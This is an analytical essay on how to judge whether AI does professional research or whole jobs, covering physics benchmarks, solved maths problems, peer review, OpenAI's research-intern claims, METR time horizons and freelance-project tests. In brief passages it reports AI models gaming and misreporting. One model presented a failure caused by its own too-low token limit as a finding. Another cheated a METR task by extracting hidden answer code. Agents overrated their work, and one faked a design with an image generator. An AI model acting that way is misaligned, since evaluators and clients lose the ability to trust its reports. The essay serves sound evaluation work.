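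GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of the 50 problems, without hints, for less than $3 each on average. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web access, each model solved 46, which suggests that they have memorised much of the physics literature. No physicist could attempt more than a fraction of these problems, so Astra's breadth here is well beyond any individual's.

The specialists made mistakes too. At first Astra seemed to have got several more answers wrong, but when the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra had been right in every one of these cases. A tester who relied on the original answer key would have scored Astra too low.

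Rechecking only the disagreements could miss errors that Astra and a specialist share. Two people who separately get the same long number are unlikely to both be wrong by coincidence, but they may have started from the same false assumption. Some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the two calculations weren't always separate. Even so, shared errors could hardly account for most of the 49.

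If the problems are a random sample, a score of 49 out of 50 gives a lower 95 percent bound of about 91 percent on the true success rate. But Chandra and colleagues collected the problems from people they knew, and some fields produce far more checkable calculations than others, so the bound applies to problems like these and not to physics as a whole. Each agent also attempted the set only once.

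Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result. Supervisors often give them to new graduate students. In a real project, a physicist first needs a theory, then a good question about it, then a way to turn the question into a calculation. Much of the research happens before there is a calculation with a checkable answer. The problem that Astra failed was less tidy than the others, and no agent solved it. It gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, and solving it meant departing slightly from the terms of the question. Chandra and colleagues included it because researchers sometimes have to work backwards from imprecise data.

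#### Code and data

Someone else can check a computational result by running the same code on the same data. This reveals invented figures and copying mistakes, but not a badly designed experiment, because the same design produces the same result.

Epoch AI gave AI systems its own staff's work, including a pilot experiment, a small trial run before a larger study. Hong and colleagues report that Astra set too low a limit on how much text each tested model could produce (the token budget), so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

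An invented example shows how much a limit on output length can distort a comparison. Suppose two models each face 100 questions, and each would answer 80 correctly without the limit. The first writes briefly, never reaches the limit and scores 80. The second writes more and runs out of room on 22 questions. If it answers 80 percent of the other 78 correctly, it scores about 62. A report would show the first model ahead by 18 points, although the models differ only in how much they write. Rerunning the code would give the same gap, and the chart would look convincing.

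A checker can find this fault by reading the failed runs. If many stop mid-sentence, the limit is the likely cause, and she can raise it and see whether the finding holds. This takes an hour or two if the researcher has published the logs, but it may be impossible if the checker has only the paper. Human researchers make this kind of mistake too, but a good one who saw 22 blank answers in every hundred would suspect the set-up before announcing a discovery.

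#### Laboratory results

Repeating a laboratory experiment takes materials, equipment, skilled people and often months. A failure to repeat it is also hard to interpret, since the original result may have been wrong or the second laboratory may have done something differently.

Sometimes a careful reading of the original data is enough to raise doubts. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab, in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and several other specialists re-examined the published measurements. They concluded that the A-Lab had misidentified most of the products and that the rest were already known, so it had not made any new materials. The robots had mixed and heated the powders, but the specialists disputed the system's automated identification of what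 they had made.

AI's record in laboratory science therefore takes longer to establish than its record in mathematics. People may be able to rely on an AI's proof within days of hearing about it, but trials of an AI's new drug take a long time.

#### Interpretation

Suppose the AI's report on the lock maker says that sales fell by 10 percent last year because a competitor launched a cheaper lock. The sales figure is easy to check, but the cause is not. Sales may instead have fallen because people bought fewer bicycles, or because the lock maker lost a big retailer.

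The checker should write down these other explanations and look for facts that would be different under each. If sales fell just as much in regions where the competitor doesn't sell its lock, the competitor is probably not the main reason. This takes time and knowledge of the business, and it may not give a clear answer. But the decision to buy the company could depend more on this one word than on all the figures in the spreadsheet.

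Most professional research contains several of these kinds of result. A paper can combine a correct calculation with a doubtful interpretation of it, so a checker should test the step that the conclusion depends on most, even when another step is easier to check.

### What the count of solved problems shows

A single famous proof could be a matter of luck, or could have been picked out because it succeeded. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoided this problem by ranking open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, in a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025, and the previous record for one year was four.

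This is much better evidence than a list of AI's best results because the ranking is based on what mathematicians had been writing about, so nobody could fill it with obscure problems that AI happened to solve. Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples also made up about a fifth of OpenAI's October release, 78 out of 372. These figures count against the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer might reach by trying enormous numbers of cases.

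The count includes both problems that AI solved and problems that people solved with a lot of help from AI, so it is weaker evidence about autonomy. It also doesn't give a success rate for a typical attempt. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it solved 372 of them, or 9 percent. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a rate of 45 percent, and the difference is probably mostly due to the choice of problems. A 91 percent failure rate would be terrible for an employer, but solving any open problems is extraordinary.

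People had also posed every problem on the list, and often spent decades making them precise. The number of these problems that AI has solved is overwhelming evidence that it can solve research problems at or above the level of the best mathematicians, but no evidence that it could have come up with the list.

### Whether it is new

A specialist can search for earlier versions of a result, as with the Erdős problems. Even careful lists can have solved problems still marked "open". Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier.

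If the search finds nothing, the result is new, but it may still contain no new idea. The answers in *TheoPhysEval* were all new in this weak sense. The specialists often made a problem by changing a few parameters in one of their own papers, and Chandra and colleagues note that researchers sometimes write "incremental papers" in the same way. An AI that can do this could produce thousands of papers that are correct and new but of little interest.

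Judging how original a deeper result is takes someone who knows the methods. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick of his own in two of OpenAI's October solutions. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model had applied it to two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as possible, also using two papers that he or a colleague had written about the trick. He was stunned, and called the solutions "deeply creative".

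Sauer points out that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If a colleague had seen that Sauer's trick would solve those two problems, nobody would have called it mere recombination. The same standard should apply to the model, even though a sceptic could say that it only recombined what Sauer had published.

Experts still disagree about particular results. Leech and colleagues quote one view that the paper on the zeta function contains "nothing much" that is original, since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Frank Calegari was more impressed by the result, which he says no one imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Both views could be right, because the first is about the method and Calegari's is about the theorem.

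A judge can make the question of originality more concrete by asking a specialist to identify the step in the argument that she would not have thought of and to name the closest earlier work. An answer such as "It's all in the 2019 paper, apart from the choice of weights" is much more useful than a score out of ten.

### What peer review can prove

Researchers usually submit their papers to journals or conferences, where other specialists review them and decide whether to accept them. People who claim that AI does professional research often cite the acceptance of an AI's paper as evidence, because the reviewers had no stake in the AI.

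The best-known early case is Sakana's test at a 2025 conference workshop, where one of its three AI-written papers scored high enough for acceptance. Sakana had arranged the test with the organisers and withdrew the paper before publication. By Sakana's own account, such workshops accept 60 to 70 percent of submissions, compared with 20 to 30 percent at the main conference, and none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. One acceptance in three is below the usual workshop rate, though three papers are too few to compare rates reliably.

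Later in 2025 the start-up Intology cleared a higher bar by getting a paper by its system Zochi into the main programme of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. But in the July 2026 test by Kirgis and colleagues, the specialists, who had worked on the same questions for months, rejected both papers. They were probably harder to satisfy than ordinary reviewers and better able to see what was missing.

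Acceptance also depends a good deal on luck. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. Each committee accepted about 23 percent of them. The committees disagreed on about 23 percent of the submissions, so each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

This luck helps a developer who submits many papers and mentions only the acceptances, so the acceptance rate across all submissions is the figure to look for.

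Even a well-deserved acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is correct. Reviewers are unpaid and short of time, and they seldom rerun the code or read the logs. They could easily have missed Astra's token limit, since the paper would have looked like a normal study with a surprising result. They can judge fairly well whether a paper reads like competent work in their field, addresses a sensible question and shows knowledge of the literature. But language models are particularly good at producing text that reads like competent work, so acceptance is probably weaker evidence about an AI's research than about a person's.

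A stronger test would mix a large batch of AI papers with human ones and send each paper to several reviewers without saying whether an AI wrote it. It would then compare acceptance rates and include an in-depth check of a random sample of both kinds.

### Whether it was worth doing

A paper's worth is harder to judge than its correctness or novelty, which are properties of the paper itself. Its worth depends on what other people can do with it, and that may take years to find out.

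Counting papers doesn't measure the value of research. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that the number of new mathematics papers has doubled in some areas in less than a year, but that the value of AI's contribution is hard to measure. As a crude substitute, it uses the rate at which people and machines solve problems from existing lists. djbinder, whose count works on the same principle, assumes that a problem is worth solving if many papers mention it. This is reasonable, although a problem can also be famous because it is old and easy to state.

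What counts as worthwhile varies by field. Leech and colleagues judge that the zeta function result has no practical use, but many other theorems that depended on an unproved assumption now hold without that assumption, and four other papers in the same release already cite the result. That is a large contribution in pure mathematics, whereas a report on the lock maker with no practical use would be a waste of money.

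Some mathematicians object to treating solved problems as the goal. Saunders (2026), in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote in September 2026 that AI laboratories are optimising for the wrong thing. djbinder describes the aim of mathematics as a better understanding of formal structures. On that view, a proof that nobody can follow is worth less than one that teaches people something, even if both are correct. That seems right, and it is a reason to ask AI for better explanations. But people may also be able to make a proof understandable afterwards, as Lei and Ren did when they rewrote the Navier–Stokes proof.

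#### Taste

Researchers call the ability to pick good problems "taste". Chandra and colleagues found it lacking in the agents they had used. When they asked for new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a person might find uninteresting. A good physicist who finds a problem too hard will look for an easier one that is just as interesting, but in their experience agents seldom do this well. Poor taste would help explain why, as they wrote in October, autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics despite being so good at calculation.

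Chandra and colleagues admit that they are describing their own experience, that they cannot quantify it, and that other researchers' experience may differ. Physicists also don't fully agree on what is interesting. The agents Chandra's team tested are older than Claude Fable 5.2, which chose its own question for Mollick's entrepreneurship paper.

Some evidence points the other way. Chan and colleagues describe an early experiment from 2025 in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Predicting which idea will work is a real part of taste, and the easiest part to test, because researchers can eventually run the experiment and check. But taste also includes judging whether it would matter if the idea worked. A researcher could be excellent at predicting which of two methods will score slightly higher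 on a benchmark without noticing that the benchmark doesn't measure anything useful.

To test taste more fully, someone could ask an AI and several professionals each to propose ten questions in a field, put all the proposals into the same format, and have experts rank them without knowing their source. The experts should rank them before anyone starts work, because a question seems better once it has led to a good result. A research funder could then pay for some of the best proposals from each side and check after two years which ones other researchers had used. The whole test would be slow and expensive, but funders already pay to have proposals ranked, so adding some from an AI to that ranking would cost them little.

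### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman set OpenAI the goals of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal. The announcement does not name a model, but according to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that GPT-6 Astra was finally the automated research intern he had wanted.

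#### What OpenAI promised

The description of OpenAI's planned AI intern changed over time. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028* describes the intern in the original plan as a system that could significantly speed up researchers' work by using enormous amounts of computation. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. In September, OpenAI defined it as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

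OpenAI would need different evidence for each wording. To show that the intern speeds up research, it would have to compare progress with and without the intern. An autonomous intern would have to complete multi-day tasks without help. The September definition is the easiest of the three to meet because it allows a person to choose the task, define it and steer the work.

#### What evidence it gave

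OpenAI published data that Fortune (2026) called unusually granular. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI computation a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. For every day a person worked, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot over the same period.

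These figures measure how much OpenAI uses agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent workdays measures the work researchers hand over, not the number of researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total.

The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. Researchers were also handing over harder work during that time, so this is decent evidence of improvement. But OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. To use invented figures, if 60 tasks out of 100 succeeded, 20 failed and 20 were uncertain, the calculated success rate would be 75 percent, but the true rate could be anything from 60 to 80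 percent.

OpenAI also reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with "under human direction" but would be hard to reconcile with "autonomous". Even the longest of these tasks would take a person only one working day, rather than the few days in the definition.

#### What outsiders found

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The Rundown AI added that the data don't isolate what Astra contributed. Willison noticed that spending per researcher began to climb steeply in late July, and his best guess was that OpenAI's staff got access to Astra then.

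Outsiders who used Astra mostly support the modest version of the claim. Latent Space's writers, who had early access and used more than 20 billion tokens, found that Astra could monitor training runs, inspect data, find and fix faults, and start again, which is much of what a junior AI engineer does. They put the cost at about $100 for two days, against $200 to $1,000 a day for a person. They were enthusiastic, and OpenAI had given them generous trial limits, but they describe specific work they saw Astra do.

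Epoch's results are consistent with this, since Astra's pilot experiment went wrong at a step that required someone to doubt the result. An intern might well make the same mistake, but a supervisor would be there to catch it.

Independent tests of autonomous research are still scarce. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company Prime Intellect ran 18 models a total of 153 times on a contest to improve the training method for a small language model, with runs of up to eight days. It chose the contest partly because agents get quick feedback on every idea. The company is not confident that the winning methods would carry over to training real models. It also says that convincing evaluations of autonomous research do not yet exist.

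OpenAI has probably built the intern it described in September, although outsiders can't confirm its figures. But a professional still plans and checks an intern's work. OpenAI says that its people set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide when to scale up, and high-level planning makes up only a tiny share of what its agents produce. OpenAI itself does not expect an automated researcher until March 2028, which counts against citing the intern as proof that AI does professional research.

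## From finished tasks to a whole job

An intern can do every assignment well and still be unable to take over her supervisor's job. The supervisor's tasks depend on each other, change during the week, and involve people who want different things. The supervisor also gets better at them over the years. A test that grades one task at a time doesn't measure most of this, so a high score doesn't show that an AI system could do the whole job.

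### When one task depends on another

Suppose the manufacturer decides to buy the lock maker, and the analyst has twenty tasks to finish before the contract is ready. Each uses the results of the one before, and a mistake in any of them spoils the outcome. If an AI system has a 90 percent chance of success at each task, and its failures are independent, its chance of succeeding at all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. For a 90 percent chance overall, it would need to succeed at each task 99.5 percent of the time.

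A human analyst who was right 90 percent of the time would also have a 12 percent chance if nobody caught her mistakes. Offices function because people catch such mistakes. Suppose someone checks each result before the next task begins. If the checker finds a failure, the AI gets one more try, again with a 90 percent chance of success. If the checker catches a share *c* of the failures, the chance of success at each task becomes 0.90 + 0.10 × *c* × 0.90.

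| Share of failures caught | Success at each task | Success at all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 12% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 32% |
| 80% | 97.2% | 57% |
| 95% | 98.6% | 75% |
| All | 99% | 82% |

The AI's first attempts are equally good in every row, so we can't infer much about the whole project from the success rate on separate tasks until we know how good the checking is.

A second try helps only if the AI can sometimes do the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an AI fails only on tasks it can never do, its chance of finishing all twenty tasks alone stays at 12 percent, however good the checks are.

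Even twenty correct results can lead to a bad purchase. The valuation might include the lock maker's patents, while the draft contract lets the seller keep them. If each document did what was asked, a grader who marked them separately would find nothing wrong. The analyst would probably notice the conflict, because she had read both documents or because a lawyer had mentioned it in conversation.

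AI systems can do some of this coordination. Latent Space found that Astra could direct subagents, evaluate their work, and stay coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. But Astra can read a record of everything its subagents do, whereas an AI would have to know to ask the lawyer about her remark at lunch, because it isn't on record.

### How long a task can AI finish?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known attempt to measure AI's ability to do long assignments on a single scale. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the professionals took. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which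 the predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

A 12-hour horizon means that the AI has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 12 hours. The AI itself is usually several times faster. Several short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The curve is logistic, an S shape that falls from near 100 percent for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. It has a simple form in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

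odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*b*

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

虎嗅网 gave Astra's horizons in September as 12 hours at 50 percent success and 70 minutes at 80 percent, which determine the rest of the curve. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4, so (720/70)^*b* = 4 and *b* ≈ 0.595. For a 40-hour task, the odds are (12/40)^0.595 ≈ 0.49, so the chance of success is 0.49/1.49, or about 33 percent. A 95 percent success rate means odds of 19, which correspond to a task length of about five minutes.

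An employer can't safely conclude that Astra could finish a third of week-long assignments, or that she should trust it to work alone only on five-minute ones.

The 12 hours and 70 minutes are press figures, and newer coverage gives a much longer horizon. METR published an update on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that is a 50 percent horizon, Astra has a 50 percent chance of finishing a 40-hour task, not 33 percent. If its success rate falls just as steeply as tasks get longer, its 80 percent horizon would be almost four hours.

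The curve is also poorly measured for very long tasks. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's suite had few of these tasks and that the human times for them were more often guesses. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The November update added longer tasks, but most of the human times in it are estimates too.

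A few faulty tasks can ruin the result at the short end. If 5 percent of the tasks are impossible because of a bug, a perfect system would score 95 percent at every length and so would have no 99 percent horizon. This is one reason METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. The curve above would put Astra's at 19 seconds, which is hard to believe.

Cheating complicates the measurement further. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs with cheating.

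#### From METR's tasks to real ones

Even an accurately measured horizon of a working week would not mean that AI could do a week of the analyst's work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so that they are fair to people who have never seen them before. The human times therefore come from people who, like a new freelancer, don't know the project. An employee who already knows it would often be faster, and might finish a "40-hour task" in a few days.

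The November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal mentions signs of progress. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model was clearly below it a year earlier. These tasks are too few to predict how fast models will improve.

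OpenAI has found a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the tasks its employees give its models. Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate time horizons for real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80 percent success, he estimated horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

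The size of this gap is uncertain. Naam's ratio for OpenAI implies a benchmark horizon of almost nine hours at 80 percent. If the benchmark horizon is instead 虎嗅网's 70 minutes, the real-work horizon is only about four times shorter, and if it is the almost four hours derived above, the real-work horizon is about 15 times shorter. These comparisons also assume that all the figures describe similar models. But the real-work horizon is shorter in every comparison, and it is the relevant one for a claim about jobs. Some of the failures on real work probably come from vague requests or missing files, which are a normal part of a job.

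### Freelance projects

Time horizons assume that work that takes people longer is harder for AI, but this assumption doesn't hold for the freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work in 23 fields, or about 25 hours each.

By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score from 2.5 to 15.8 percent, or about 38 of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety found that the models did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that take people longer. The models could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, like transcribing music or playtesting a game in real time, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours.

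This is evidence against treating a job as a long series of steps that each carry the same small risk of failure. If errors accumulated steadily, the longest projects would have failed most often. Instead, success seems to depend on whether a project contains something the AI can't do at all. The twenty tasks at the lock maker are probably similar. An AI that always fails at just one of them can't complete the purchase alone.

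In one failed project, the client wanted a three-dimensional model of an engagement ring with a different stone, plus realistic pictures of it. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. In another, the client wanted a floor plan and a picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture but faked it with an image generator, and its actual model of the room was misshapen and had no surface textures.

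Agents tended to overrate their own work, so the Center for AI Safety added a critic, a separate agent that opened the files and compared them with the client's request. The worker agent revised its project until the critic approved it or the money ran out. This improved the results, although most of the finished projects still fell short. The score therefore rose because the harnesses improved as well as the models.

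AI judges have weaknesses too. When the Center for AI Safety tried one, it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent. To discover the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the design software and look at the room from several sides, and operating software is one of the things today's agents do worst.

The July results predate Astra and Fable 5.2, so the score may well be higher now. But even a very high score would cover only part of a job, because a freelance project starts after the client has decided what she wants and ends before she has to deal with the consequences.

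### Three tasks from one person's job

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate some of his work. He picked three tasks that he or his colleagues had done, spent between half an hour and an hour on each with the best agents available, and asked whether he would use the result. He also wrote down when he expected AI to succeed, so readers can check his predictions later.

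| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Date by which he gave even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for a complex economic model | The site worked, but many predictions were wrong and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many small errors that he would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
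| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | The main text reached Substack, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The economic model has more than forty parameters, and Ho guessed that rebuilding its website would take a person several days. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, quickly made a version that looked good, but its forecasts of economic growth were far from the real model's. For the article, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments, and it fixed some problems but introduced others.

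Ho considered the third task, which takes him about two hours, boring grunt work. Claude could not copy the whole document at once, so it read it one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, did better with the main text but garbled the footnotes. At one point, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

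A benchmark for researchers would probably not include the task of moving footnotes. But an AI that can write an article and not publish it still needs a person to publish it, who must understand the article well enough to notice that the footnotes are false.

Ho's forecasts have a few weeks left to run. His forecast about the website now looks too cautious, because he based it on an expected time horizon of roughly a day by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra also expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and seven weeks later she called her forecasts much too conservative. Computer use has improved as well. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7 percent and takes about 75 minutes. But Epoch found this autumn that no model's work met its standard for employees, so Ho's doubts about the article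 may prove more accurate.

We can't learn much about other people's jobs from three tasks that were done for Ho and judged by him. He suggests that lawyers, economists and mathematicians run the same exercise on their own work. This would require few resources, and the dated forecasts would be especially valuable because people couldn't decide afterwards that they had expected the result.

### When the bottleneck moves

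Even if AI could do all three tasks, Ho would not expect to lose his job. He would spend his time on something else, and that work would then limit how much gets done. He gives the example of Epoch's podcast, which the staff used to prepare for by thinking of good questions. If Claude became better at that, the hard part would be understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions during the conversation.

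In the invented example used earlier, the manufacturer's research staff spent 100 hours a month checking figures, 200 writing company reports and 100 advising executives on what to investigate. Suppose AI took over all the checking and writing, instantly and without errors. The staff could then spend all 400 hours giving advice instead of 100, so the department could handle four times as many requests. Further improvements in the AI's checking or writing would not raise that limit, because people would still need the same amount of time to advise on each request.

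If the staff also had to spend 50 hours reviewing each month's worth of AI reports, every 100 hours of advice would require 50 hours of review, and the department could handle only 400/150, or about 2.7 times, as many requests. Reviewing AI reports was not on the original list of duties, so a tester working from that list would have concluded that AI could do the work that took three quarters of the department's hours, and missed the review that would now take up a third of the staff's time.

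Even if this argument is right, the analysts could still lose their jobs. If the executives have no use for four times as many reports, the company may keep only a quarter of the staff. AI may also learn to give the advice. Ho expects the last bottlenecks to disappear a handful of years after AI can do large chunks of his work. He argues that people who say a job "is just" one activity, and then predict when AI will manage that activity, will usually expect automation too soon. Nobody has a full list of what a job involves, and some of it becomes visible only when everything around it is automated.

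The same applies to claims about AGI. If someone defines a researcher's job as writing papers, a system that writes papers does the job by definition. A tester should therefore ask what the professionals did with their time after AI took over the task.

### Learning on the job

A new analyst probably writes worse reports than an AI does now. After three years, she knows which spreadsheets are out of date and which executives read only the first page. Much of an experienced employee's value comes from this kind of learning, and a test made up of separate tasks can't measure it because nothing learned in one task carries over to the next.

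Epoch's EBR-bench has models play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly to test directly whether they learn from their mistakes. Models that do should play better in later games. When Mantell and Stewart announced the benchmark in July 2026, Epoch had seen little evidence of such improvement. Two weeks before, Epoch had launched MirrorCode, in which AI works alone for up to weeks at a time on rebuilding real programs, and the best model scored 56 percent. So AI could already keep working for a very long time, even though it did not get noticeably better with practice.

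Astra, which came out in September, quickly learned the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. According to 虎嗅网, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average. It worked out the rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of each game. But 虎嗅网 adds that the shorthand is thrown away when the game ends, so Astra carries nothing over from one task to the next.

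A harness that keeps notes can preserve facts, but it helps less with skills that the analyst couldn't put into words. AI companies also release a better model every few months, which might improve the reports more than a year's practice improves an analyst's. But the new model comes with no more knowledge of this particular company than the old one had.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed a test that includes learning in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). In his Turing-AGI Test, the subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work that the subject doesn't know about in advance. The work might begin with training as a call centre operator, followed by real calls and regular feedback. The AI passes if it does the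 work as well as a skilled person.

For the analyst's job, a judge might explain how the company values businesses on Monday, ask for the report on the lock maker on Tuesday, and change the deadline on Wednesday. On Thursday a colleague could supply sales figures that contradict the accounts. On Friday the chief executive would question the subject about the report. This test would cover much of what the published benchmarks leave out, and developers could not train a model on the tasks beforehand because the tasks would not exist yet.

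The result depends on how many judges and how many kinds of work a system would have to face, and Ng does not specify either. One successful week as a call centre operator demonstrates only a single task, though an unusually realistic one. If judges drew occupations at random, passing 14 such tests in a row would support a claim that the system could pass in about 81 percent of occupations, by the same formula as before, and passing 29 in a row would support 90 percent. Those tests would take months of work from judges and from the professionals in the comparison. A few days is also too short to assess some parts of a job, such as whether colleagues come to trust the AI or whether the company regrets buying the lock maker.

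### What happens in workplaces

AI companies are good places to look for evidence of whether AI can do whole jobs. Their staff have the best models, know how to use them, and do much of their work on a computer. If the work there still requires people, a lack of attempts to replace them is probably not the reason.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much of a programmer's job it can do. The 88 percent figure doesn't measure how much work people did on those changes, though, since steering can mean a single sentence or a day of corrections.

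A month later, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress in an interview (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models. His claim is compatible with the 88 percent, because a tool can greatly speed up a profession without being able to replace anyone in it.

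Anthropic seems to be in a similar position. METR spent 11 weeks there examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed some 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. A doubling would be a very large effect, and evidence about how much AI contributes to research, but it wouldn't show that AI can do a researcher's job, since the researchers were still there.

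虎嗅网 describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself. It fell behind on the rent, approved requests for time off without thinking about them, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Paying rent and answering a leave request are easy tasks, and an AI would probably get near-perfect scores on them in a benchmark. This AI had trouble noticing that the rent was due and considering who would be left to serve customers. One shop is a very small sample, though, and many new shops with human managers also lose money.

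Employment figures are harder to interpret. In the same article, 虎嗅网 cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than expected. AI may be doing the bounded assignments that companies used to give beginners, while experienced people keep the rest of the job, which would explain both findings. The figures don't establish this, since growing companies may simply be able to afford more AI.

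### Doing the work without holding the job

Contrary to the assumption so far, AI may not have to fit into a job designed for a person. Companies bundle tasks into jobs partly because a person can be in only one place, needs time to learn, and forgets things. An AI could do a profession's work without being anything like an employee.

The manufacturer might not need an analyst's report. A few hundred agents could follow every lock maker in the world and keep a valuation of each one up to date, and the chief executive could ask them questions whenever she liked. Nobody would have to remember that a rival was for sale three years ago, because the agents could search the archive. Cheap repeated attempts with good checks would also raise the chance of completing all twenty tasks. An AI that could not take part in a Zoom call would still fail a test like Ng's, but that might not matter to the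 company.

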